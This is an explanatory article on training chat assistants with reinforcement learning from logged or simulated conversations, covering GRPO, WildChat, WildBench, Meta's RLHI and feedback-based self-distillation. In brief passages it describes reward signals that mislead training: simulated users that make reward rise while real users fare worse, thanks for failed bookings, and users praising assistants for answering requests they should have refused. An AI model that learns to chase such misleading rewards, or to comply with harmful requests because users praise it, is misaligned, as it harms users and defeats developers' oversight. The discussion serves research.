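# Training chat assistants on logged conversations or on simulated ones

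## Two ways to train a chat assistant on conversations

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model trained to answer people's messages. A language model is a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training in three phases. Developers train the model to predict a great deal of ordinary text, then to imitate good answers. In many cases they then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

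Developers can get conversations for reinforcement learning in two ways. They can take logged conversations between real people and an assistant (usually an older model than the one in training) and have the new model write a fresh reply at some point in each. Or they can have the new model hold whole conversations with a user simulator, a second language model that writes the user's side. Logs provide messages from real users, but the new model's practice stops after one reply, whereas a simulated conversation can continue for as many turns as the developers' budget allows.

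### Rewards, judges and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply, given the conversation so far. The reward is a number that measures how good a reply was. A short program can check the answer to a maths problem. A cover letter has no single correct answer, so developers often use a judge model to score it, which is another language model with written criteria in its prompt. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), a UC Berkeley study that trained assistants both ways, used judges that scored responses from 0 to 10 on how well they met the user's intent, how useful they were and how clear they were.

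Something then has to turn scores into changes in the policy. Suh and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage of a reply = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

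Suppose the policy writes five replies and the judge gives them 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 points. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so the advantages are −1.5, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.5. Training raises the probability of every token in the replies with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative advantages. The reply with 6 points has no effect, though in a weaker group it would have had a positive advantage. If all five replies get the same score, the policy learns nothing from the scores. To keep training stable, the method caps how much credit one update can give for changing a token's probability and penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

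PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO is based on, trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward and compares each reply's reward with that estimate. GRPO saves memory by omitting this network. However, Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt, because it calculates a reply's advantage only by comparison with the other replies in its group. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers per question. Suh and colleagues, whose samples were whole conversations that took much more computation to generate, used only five.

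### One reply to a logged conversation

Single-turn training cuts a logged conversation into prefixes. A prefix is the conversation up to and including one of the user's messages, so a conversation with *n* user messages yields *n* prefixes.

Suh and colleagues print a real conversation that shows how this works. A user asked for help turning a website into a PDF, and the assistant, one of OpenAI's GPT models, listed some steps. The user replied, "Can you do that for me?", and the assistant apologised that it was only a text-based AI. The two user messages give two prefixes. The first is the opening request alone. The second also includes the old model's list of steps and the user's question, so the policy has to continue from a list it did not write. For each prefix, the policy writes five replies, the judge scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.

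Single-turn training does not use the old model's own answer at that point, the apology, whereas plain imitation trains the new model to reproduce the logged reply. Zhao and colleagues tried imitation on an early portion of their logs. Their model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, averaged 6.35 out of 10 on a standard chat test graded by GPT-4, compared with 7.94 for GPT-3.5, one of the models it had learned to copy. A policy trained on scores for its own replies is limited instead by the judge's ability to recognise better ones.

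Training on logged conversations stops after one reply because the user's next message in the log was a response to the old model's reply. If the new policy answered the PDF request by asking which website it was, "Can you do that for me?" would be an odd response, and nobody knows what the user would have written instead. So the policy writes one reply and receives a reward, and training moves on to another prefix. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees a situation, makes a choice and receives a reward, and the choice has no further consequences.

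### A whole conversation with a simulated user

In a simulated rollout, a simulator supplies the missing user reactions. The rollout begins with an opening message, which may come from a log or from the simulator. The policy replies, the simulator writes the user's next message based on the exchange so far, and the two alternate until the simulator outputs an end-of-conversation marker or the conversation reaches a length limit. Suh and colleagues set the limit at five user messages, enough to cover 91% of the conversations in their logs. A judge then scores the conversation.

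The simulator needs a goal to act on. In the Berkeley set-up, it receives a one-line summary of a real user's goal, which another language model writes from a log. The judge also receives this summary, but the policy has to infer the goal from the messages, as it would with a person.

*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a simulator as a probability distribution over the next message, given the conversation so far and a description of the person speaking. Two kinds are common. A prompted simulator is an ordinary assistant model with instructions to play a user. A fine-tuned simulator is a model that developers have trained further to predict users' messages in logged conversations. The choice matters a good deal because the policy gets no training on user behaviour that the simulator never produces.

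GRPO can be applied to whole conversations with little change. The group now consists of several conversations from one starting point, each with a single reward at the end. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), which applies the method to conversations between copies of one model, each conversation gets one advantage, which applies to every earlier turn and every token in it. This is crude, because a clumsy second reply in a conversation that ended well is reinforced as strongly as the good fourth reply that rescued it. Only repetition over many conversations separates the two. The comparison within a group also has to be fair. Suh and colleagues gave some of their simulated users personalities and used the same one for all five conversations in a group, since otherwise a good reply to an impatient user could have looked worse than a mediocre reply to an easy one.

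Developers can also score each turn. *DeepSeekMath* does something similar for the steps of a mathematical argument. A step's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from that step to the end. If the same rule were applied to a conversation, a reply's advantage would include its own reward and those of later replies, but not those of earlier ones.

### Three differences that can come apart

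People tend to talk about the two methods as packages, but they differ in three ways, and a developer can set each one separately.

One difference is who wrote the earlier assistant replies. An older model wrote those in a log, while the policy being trained writes those in a rollout. The history mismatch is the difference between the conversation histories in the logs and those the trained assistant produces. When GPT-3.5 wrote the logged replies, an assistant trained on them learns to recover from GPT-3.5's mistakes, some of which it would never make, and gets no training in recovering from its own.

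The two methods also differ in who writes the later user messages. Single-turn training generates none, while in a rollout the simulator writes them. Any difference between the simulator's reactions and people's, called the simulator gap, directly affects what the policy learns.

The last is whether the reward counts later turns. This depends on the scoring rule as well as on whether there is a simulator, since a developer can simulate a full conversation and still reward each reply only for its own quality.

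| Set-up | Earlier assistant replies | Later user messages | Does the reward count later turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn training | Older model | None | No |
| Simulated rollout, one score at the end | Policy | Simulator | Yes |
| Simulated rollout, each reply scored alone | Policy | Simulator | No |
| Short rollout from a logged prefix | Older model, then policy | Simulator | Yes, for a few turns |

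Suh and colleagues propose the set-up in the bottom row as future work. A simulator's errors build up as the conversation moves away from the logs, so starting from the opening of a logged conversation and simulating only a turn or two keeps the errors small. But a policy trained to look only one or two turns ahead may never learn that a clarifying question can improve the conversation later on.

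Simulated conversations can also be logged. In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), a framework for training assistants to help users work out what they want, a simulated user talks with an assistant, and several replies are sampled and ranked at each turn. Developers can use the results for live reinforcement learning or store them for later training. Stored histories stay fixed while the policy changes, so they no longer match the conversations the current policy would produce. Logs of real conversations have the same problem, but they have the advantage of containing real users' messages.

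Some evidence suggests that training on single replies makes models perform worse in later turns, though it comes from reasoning problems, not chat. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained with single-turn reinforcement learning tended to repeat their first answer when the user said it was wrong. With DAPO, a relative of GRPO, a 32-billion-parameter model's share of "effective" answers, as defined in the paper, fell from 78.0% to 65.7%. Logged prefixes contain second and third messages, including complaints, so a chat assistant trained on logs may well have less of this problem.

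### A cover letter, now or later

An invented example shows how the choice of reward can change which reply is better. A user types only, "Write me a cover letter for a marketing job." If the assistant drafts at once, the letter will be generic and score 6 points. If it first asks about the applicant's experience and the employer, the question scores only 3, since the user still has no letter, but the answer lets the assistant write one that scores 9.

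Under single-turn training, the draft scores 6 and the question scores 3. In a GRPO group of two drafts and two questions, the average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so each draft gets an advantage of +1 and each question gets −1. After enough such updates, the policy stops asking questions, even when the user would have been glad to answer.

With a simulated rollout, the result depends on how the developers score the conversation. If the judge scores what the user ended up with, asking wins 9 to 6. If the reward is the sum over replies, asking wins 12 to 6, but a sum also rewards the assistant for prolonging the conversation. If the reward is the average over replies, asking gets (3 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6, and the two choices tie. If each reply is rewarded only with its own score, asking again loses 3 to 6, even with a simulator.

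So far the user always answers. Real people sometimes don't. Suppose that a user who does not answer simply leaves, so that the conversation ends with 3 points, and that the reward is the final result. If a share *p* of users answer, asking earns on average

9*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 6*p*

which beats the 6 points for a draft only when more than half of users answer. Now let the simulator answer 90% of the time and people 40%. In training, asking earns 8.4 points, and the policy learns to ask. With people it earns 5.4, which is worse than drafting. The developers would have watched the reward climb throughout training while the assistant got worse for its users.

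A gap between the simulator and real people does not always produce the wrong policy. If people answer 70% of the time and the simulator 90%, asking is the better choice with either (7.2 points against 6), so training on the simulator still teaches the assistant to ask. Single-turn training does not, and loses 1.2 points per conversation. In this example, simulator training produces the right policy as long as the simulator's answer rate and the public's are on the same side of 50%.

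Developers of prompted simulators set that percentage themselves, perhaps without noticing. The standard instructions in Suh and colleagues' study, taken from an earlier project, tell the simulated user to start with vague requests and "Let the AI ask for clarification". An impatient character in the same study answers questions as briefly as possible or deflects them with "just guess". An assistant trained with one of these simulated users will learn to use clarifying questions differently from an assistant trained with the other.

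Telling the judge to give a good question 7 points would get the policy to ask questions in single-turn training. But choosing that score requires the same guess about how people respond to questions that a simulator makes, and no simulated user ever leaves the conversation to show that the guess was wrong.

### Simulated users before language models

These methods are older than chatbots. Around 2000, researchers who built telephone systems for tasks such as booking flights wanted them to learn when to ask, when to confirm and when to stop. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) showed how to treat a dialogue as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Learning this way takes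 a great many dialogues, and collections of real ones were small, so several groups fitted a statistical model of the user to the dialogues they had and trained the system in simulated dialogues with that model.

In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, a 2005 Cambridge University paper, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues tested how the choice of simulated user affects what a dialogue system learns. They built three simulated users from 697 real dialogues with 97 people. The simplest chose its response by looking only at the system's last action. A booking system had to obtain four details (the two cities, the date and the time). It lost 1 point for each action and gained 20 for finishing, and it learned through 100,000 simulated dialogues with each simulated user.

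Even the system trained on the simplest simulated user seemed excellent when tested on that same simulator, scoring 129.9 points against 108.2 for the best hand-designed system. Its score fell to 62.9 on the most elaborate of the three simulated users. Systems trained on the better simulators still did well on the simplest one. All these scores came from a formula based on details obtained and time taken, and no person tried any of the learned systems.

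The systems' habits were more informative than their scores. Every system had learned to open by asking for all four details at once, which no hand-designed system did. Asking so many questions together caused no problems with the simulated users, but the Cambridge group expected that real callers would misunderstand, be misunderstood, or hang up.

Schatzmann and colleagues also tried to test their systems on the logs, without a simulator. The learned behaviour rarely occurred in the real dialogues, so there was no record of how callers would have responded to it. Single-turn training has the same problem today. They instead checked whether real dialogues that resembled the learned strategy had gone better. The correlation was positive but weak, at most 0.28 over the whole collection.

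### WildChat and WildBench

Most public work in this area draws on WildChat, a collection of 1,039,785 chatbot conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. Zhao and colleagues gathered them by putting two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in about 76% of the conversations. Visitors needed no account but had to agree that the researchers could collect and share their conversations.

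These users had found a free chatbot on a site for developers, so they weren't representative of the public, or even of ChatGPT's customers. About 22% of the traffic came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China, and 53% of the turns were in English. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of the opening requests were for help with writing or for creative writing, and under 7% were for code. Automatic filters flagged about a tenth of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. Much of the traffic was also formulaic. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing such collections, revealed a cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Suh and colleagues removed English conversations whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times in the collection, and this eliminated over a third of the English conversations.

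Most of the conversations are short. Only 41% have more than one exchange, and the average is about 2.5. Old replies still matter, because each exchange gives one prefix and long conversations therefore yield more prefixes. The release contains 2,639,415 exchanges, of which only 1,039,785 are openings. In the other 61%, the policy has to continue from replies that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote.

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and includes conversations with newer models, chiefly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. However, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found such large spikes of apparently non-conversational traffic that it left out everything from September 2024 on. The stock-phrase filter that Suh and colleagues used removed a third of the older English conversations and three quarters of the newer ones.

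Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built the *WildBench* test from conversations that the WildChat team had held back from release, so that a model trained on WildChat would not have seen them. They kept English conversations of at most five exchanges, dropped toxic ones and near-duplicates, and used only the last conversation from each device. Three language models rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers removed tasks that all three rated easy. People then reviewed the remaining tasks and settled on 1,024.

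In each task, the model under test receives the start of a real conversation, with up to four earlier exchanges, and writes one reply. A judge model grades the reply using a checklist specific to that task. The checklist for an essay on the G20 summit, for example, includes items on whether the essay exceeds 1,200 words and whether it contains the ancient Indian references the user wanted. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote the checklists, and people reviewed them. In the original version, GPT-4-Turbo then scores the reply from 1 to 10 or compares it with replies from three other models. Suh and colleagues instead had three newer judge models vote on whether the reply satisfied each item. When they compared two assistants, the one whose reply satisfied more items won the task.

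WildBench uses no human graders, but its rankings agree with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Lin and colleagues report correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 for the leading models, depending on the scoring method. This is good evidence that WildBench can tell a strong model from a weak one, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish two versions of the same small model that differ only in how they were trained, which is the comparison at issue here. The format also favours single-turn training because, as Suh and colleagues point out, that training practises exactly the task WildBench tests, which is writing one reply to a fixed, real prefix. An assistant that would have asked a useful question two messages earlier gets no credit for it, because another model has already written that part of the conversation.

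## Meta and ETH Zurich: learning from users' follow-up messages

Single-turn training discards whatever the user wrote after the logged reply, because that message responds to an older model's words, but the message still contains information about that reply. One WildChat user asked for a 2,000-word essay and then wrote back "i said 2000 + word", which identifies the problem more precisely than a judge model's score would. Meta published a training method based on such follow-up messages, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), in September 2025, and a group led from ETH Zurich published another in March 2026. For ordinary chat, both methods learn from logs without a user simulator.

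### How often users give feedback

Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's user messages into five kinds for RLHI (*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 2025). Opening requests made up 27.07%, new requests 40.40%, and retries with feedback 26.51%. In a retry with feedback, the user asks for the same thing again and adds a correction or a further wish. Retries without feedback made up 4.77%, and only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction, since contented users often leave without replying. Excluding opening requests, a little over a third of messages were retries with feedback. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83.15% of all user messages.

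The distinction between a retry and a new request is imprecise. GPT-4o was given two of the user's requests but not the assistant's reply between them. In one of the paper's examples of feedback, a user asked what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then asked how different social classes there see it. The second question could just as well have come from someone who liked the first answer.

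Other counts are very different. For *WILDREWARD*, a Tsinghua University project, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had an open OpenAI model classify 10,000 follow-ups from a later WildChat release. The model was told to choose neutral unless the evidence was strong, and it labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) at New York University labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn on. Their sample is small, and they count rephrasing a request and asking for missing information as negative feedback. But they found that GPT-4o-mini missed almost two thirds of the feedback that people had marked in their fully labelled conversations, so counts by language models may well be too low. All three groups agree that praise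 is rare.

### Meta's rewrites

The first version of RLHI uses retries with feedback. Jin and colleagues give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Meta model they are training, its earlier reply and the user's complaint, and have it write an improved reply. The two replies form a preference pair, with the improved one preferred. The training input ends with the original request, so the model has to learn to write the better reply without the complaint.

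Its prompt also contains a persona, a list of up to five points about how the user likes to be answered. A language model writes this list from the user's conversations. The persona is meant to tie a correction to the kind of person who made it, so that one user's demand for statistics does not lead to statistics in everyone's answers.

Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs and needs no numerical reward while it runs. It compares the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference:

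margin = log(policy's probability of the rewrite ÷ reference's probability of it) − log(policy's probability of the original ÷ reference's probability of it)

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the margin affects the loss. At the start the policy equals the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training makes the rewrite 1,000 times as likely as before and the original 1,000 times less likely. Small changes to each token's probability can produce this shift, because the probability of a reply is a product over hundreds of tokens. The margin is then 13.8, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.22. As a pair's loss shrinks, the pair has less influence on further updates, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

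Before training, a reward model (a language model trained to output a score for a reply) removes rewrites that score below the original. Further filters remove pairs whose rejected reply is short or very poor, and pairs with a large gap between the two scores, since these often come from unclear requests. With the filters, training on the rewrites raised the model's score on Meta's user-based test by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 points without them.

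### Rewards that depend on the user

Most requests in the logs have no complaint after them, and the second version of RLHI covers these. The policy writes 64 replies to a logged prefix, and a reward model scores each one based partly on the user's persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a pair for DPO, and the policy keeps generating replies for new pairs as it is trained.

This is close to Suh and colleagues' single-turn training, except that it uses a reward model instead of a judge model and one pair instead of GRPO's group average. The follow-up to a particular reply affects training only through the persona, which is based on everything the user has written.

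Jin and colleagues' survey of 5,000 WildChat users suggests that a persona could help with answer length. About half the users wanted long, informative answers and 36% wanted concise ones, so any fixed preference about length will disappoint many people. Users agreed much more on tone, with 84.5% preferring a serious and formal style and 4.9% a casual one.

### Complaints about replies that Llama did not write

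WildChat's replies came from GPT models, and Meta did not want to train on them. Jin and colleagues therefore kept the users' messages and replaced the GPT replies with new ones written by Llama. This reduces the history mismatch, since the earlier replies now come from the model that training starts from. But users wrote their next messages in response to the original GPT replies.

Whether the message still fits depends on what it asks for. "Make them creative" fits after almost any list of ideas. "i said 2000 + word" fits if Llama's essay was also too short. A complaint about an error in the third paragraph probably does not fit, because Llama's third paragraph is different. Llama would then have to fix an error that its first reply may not contain, and that reply would count as the worse of the pair even if it was good.

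Jin and colleagues report no check of how often this happened. They say Llama wrote the replies from the "surrounding context", which leaves unclear whether it could see the complaint when it wrote the reply the complaint was supposed to be about. Their filter catches rewrites that score worse than the original, but a rewrite can score higher for reasons unrelated to the complaint. RLHI therefore uses real users' messages but pairs them with replies those users were not reacting to.

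### What RLHI achieved

Jin and colleagues tested the models on the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. Each model wrote a reply to every user message, and o3, an OpenAI model, judged that reply against ChatGPT's original. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the new reply won when the tested model had no persona in its prompt.

| Training | Fit with the user's preferences | Following instructions | Overall |
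|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without seeing the old reply or the follow-up | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Rewards that ignore the user's history | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Rewards that use the user's history | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

The second row is the key baseline, in which Llama tried again without seeing the complaint. The resulting pairs raised the overall score by 13.8 points. Including the complaints added another 5.7 points, so about 70% of the improvement needed no user feedback. Using a persona to score replies added 3.4 points overall, mostly through a better fit with the user's preferences.

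Ten people also judged 50 replies each, without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the rewrite-trained model to the untrained Llama in 72.6% of comparisons, and preferred the reward-trained model to it in 74.0%. However, the participants were not the users who had written the messages, and they never compared either model with the baselines. Their votes show that the training as a whole improved Llama, but the evidence that users' complaints contributed still comes from o3.

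The paper's most prominent result, 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, is weak evidence about learning from users. AlpacaEval is a set of 805 single prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a reference model's, with a correction for length. The version with personas in the reward scored 77.9%, but the same training without any user history scored 77.0%. The version that learns from complaints scored 35.2%, up from 20.9% for the untrained model but barely above the 34.7% for rewrites made without using the complaints.

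In an experiment with simulated users, RLHI also raised Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. No public collection contained suitable conversations, so Jin and colleagues built 10,000 from maths solutions in which people had already marked the faulty steps. A simulated user looked up the first faulty step and wrote something like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Real users rarely know so precisely where a solution goes wrong. The experiment also had no baseline in which Llama rewrote its solutions without feedback, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the feedback.

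### ETH Zurich's signal for each token

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of self-distillation that uses follow-ups without writing any new replies. It relies on a model usually being able to identify what to change once it has read a complaint. The method runs the same model over a logged reply twice, once normally and once with the follow-up message added to its context, and compares the two sets of probabilities.

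Call the conversation so far *x*, the logged reply *y* and the follow-up *o*. In the second pass, the prompt contains *o* with a note that it is a future user message and should guide the answer. The signal for the *i*-th token of the reply is

*A*ᵢ = log [ π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) ÷ π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, earlier tokens) ]

where π is the model's probability. The signal is positive if the follow-up makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Training then treats *A*ᵢ as the token's advantage.

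The formula follows from a simple aim, which is to make the model behave without the follow-up as it would with it. Let π(*v*) be the probability of the next token *v* without the follow-up and *h*(*v*) the probability with it. A standard measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

gap = Σ π(*v*) log [π(*v*) ÷ *h*(*v*)]

summed over all possible tokens. Keep *h* fixed and differentiate with respect to the model's parameters:

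∇gap = Σ ∇π(*v*) log [π(*v*) ÷ *h*(*v*)] + Σ ∇π(*v*)

The last sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since ∇π(*v*) = π(*v*) ∇log π(*v*), what remains is

∇gap = −Σ π(*v*) ∇log π(*v*) log [*h*(*v*) ÷ π(*v*)]

Reducing the gap therefore means raising each token's log-probability in proportion to log [*h*(*v*) ÷ π(*v*)], which is the signal above. To save computation, the method uses only the token that appears in the reply at each position. This gives the right update on average, provided the policy wrote the reply.

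In the paper's main example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented but follow the pattern.

| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| comma | 0.70 | 0.07 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |

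Training barely changes the probability of "YES" but makes a comma after it much less likely. Most of the comma's lost probability shifts to ending the reply there. GRPO would have given every token in this reply the same advantage, so a low score would have penalized the correct "YES" too.

Kleine Buening and colleagues looked at the signals for 24 conversations with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model. When a user asked for an email in a more formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative signals. When the user changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the signals were close to zero. This helps with real logs, where a large share of follow-ups have nothing to do with the last reply.

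The group also argues theoretically that the signal, summed over a reply, equals the user's unstated reward for it, apart from a normalising term. One assumption is that the model treats the follow-up as Bayesian evidence about which reply came before it. Taken literally, this would have the opposite of the intended effect in the YES or NO case. People complain about extra words mostly after wordy replies, so the model would treat the complaint as evidence of a wordy reply and assign one a higher probability. In practice, the researchers prompt the model to use the message as guidance, and the method depends on the model doing that well. The authors call their assumptions idealised, and I would put more weight on the experiments.

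### Replies from the wrong model

The derivation holds only if the policy wrote the reply. In WildChat, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 wrote it, so the training objective averages over their replies instead of the policy's. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the objective.

Suppose GPT-3.5 opened 30% of its replies with an apology and hardly used bullet points, while the policy opens 1% with an apology and overuses bullet points. The logs will contain many complaints about apologies and almost none about bullet points, so training will mostly correct a fault the policy barely has and leave the common one in place. The standard correction is to weight each reply by the policy's probability of writing it divided by the old model's probability, so apologies would count about a thirtieth as much. This requires the GPT models' token probabilities, which the logs do not contain. Kleine Buening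 and colleagues tried estimating them with a model trained to imitate the logged replies, and saw no meaningful difference in early experiments.

ETH Zurich kept each complaint with the reply that provoked it, even though another model had written that reply. Meta replaced the reply with one from its own model, so the complaint might no longer apply. Old logs cannot provide complaints about replies written by the model being trained. A company that trains on fresh conversations with its current assistant could collect them, and the ETH Zurich paper describes a version of its method for that case, but neither group tested its method on live users.

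### Results for four models

The ETH Zurich group began with a curated subset of WildChat, about 3% of the collection, chosen for conversations with signs of feedback. Some 14,000 of these conversations had at least one follow-up, and they yielded about 50,000 replies to learn from. The group trained two sizes of Qwen3 and two versions of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One Olmo version had learned only by imitating good answers (SFT), while the other had also had DPO training. Scores before and after self-distillation were:

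| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B SFT | Olmo3-7B DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| IFEval | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

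All four benchmarks were scored automatically, with no human judges. GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4.1 judged those on ArenaHard. IFEval uses programs to check whether a reply obeys instructions such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions.

Qwen3-8B and the DPO version of Olmo 3 improved on all five tests. Qwen3-4B had by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval, 8.2 points, but lost 1.2 points on ArenaHard's hard prompts, which are mostly maths and coding. The Olmo gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the DPO version's rise from 80.2 to 80.4 means it got one more prompt right. The paper suggests that the method works best when a model can already make good use of a complaint. That fits the results for Qwen3-8B better than the mixed results for Qwen3-4B.

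Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the same logged replies cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gain cannot have come from copying GPT's answers. Curation helped. Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points on AlpacaEval when trained on the curated set, but only 1.4 when trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, which also lowered its score on the hard prompts by 0.6.

Later work makes the method look less dependable. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested it as a baseline on MemoryBench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the user and comments on the assistant's replies. It raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 but lowered that of Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, from 49.8 to 48.7. The paper's own method raised the two averages to 55.9 and 53.2. It splits each follow-up into parts. Parts that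 point out something any good reply would have needed change the model's default behaviour, while optional wishes go to a separate component that decides when to apply them. In feedback from real WildChat users, only about a fifth of the parts were corrections that applied to any good reply, and over 40% were optional wishes, such as a request for a different tone. The original method trains on both in the same way, so one user's wish for a formal email makes the assistant more formal with everyone.

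The form of the feedback matters too. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small Qwen3 model on maths problems and varied the feedback it received in the second pass. A critique that repeated the model's correct steps word for word and changed only the faulty one produced sharp negative signals near the error. A complete reference solution produced weak negative signals almost everywhere, even when the model's own answer was right, because the solution was phrased differently. Average accuracy was 35.8% with the critique and 30.6% with the reference solution, on only 30 test problems. A critique that marked a step correct without repeating it also discouraged correct reasoning, and chat users almost never quote the parts of an answer they liked.

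### Feedback as a noisy signal

The NYU study is the main reason not to expect too much from follow-ups. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to prompts that had drawn complaints, with or without the complaint as input, and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate them. GPT-4 judged the results. With data from WildChat, Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, rose from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10 when the complaints were used. But on a sample of 500 WildBench tasks, using them lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. Both models scored highest on WildBench when trained on new replies to random prompts, written without any feedback.

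One explanation in the paper is that WildBench requests are detailed and clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. Another result supports this. A separate reward model preferred the complaint-guided reply to the other kind in just 9% of WildChat cases when given only the user's first request, but in 44% when also given the complaint. Many of the rewrites answered the second message at the expense of the first.

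This seems to contradict Meta's result, where complaint-guided rewrites beat rewrites from scratch by 5.7 points. Filtering may explain the difference, because the NYU group did not filter its rewrites with a reward model, and Meta's unfiltered rewrites helped very little either. But the groups also used different training methods and tests, so filtering may not be the only reason.

The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when Liu and colleagues read some of them, they found users congratulating the assistant for answering requests it should have refused. They also tried treating follow-ups like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is the simplest way to use them, and got mixed results.

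Users also thank assistants for help that failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models learn every night from simulated users' reactions to the day's work. In one set of customer-service tasks, a separate model classified the reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for. The customer could see only the conversation, not whether the booking or refund had gone through. These users were simulated, but real users also can't see the failure when an assistant gives them a confident wrong answer.

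### WildReward's filters

To reduce the noise, Peng and colleagues filtered the feedback before training a reward model on it. A language model assigned each follow-up to one of five levels, from explicit rejection to clear satisfaction. The group moved some neutral cases to the positive side because the user had praised a closely related answer within two turns, and discarded the rest. This left 186,000 replies with labels from 1 to 4. The reward model, WildReward, estimates the probabilities that a reply's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is 1 plus their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

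Such training is sensitive to even a small amount of misleading feedback. Users often complain when an assistant rightly refuses a harmful request, and the group found and corrected about 572 of these complaints, roughly 0.3% of the data. With the correction, the 4-billion-parameter version preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without it. However, the correction also lowered accuracy on harmless requests that deserved a normal answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

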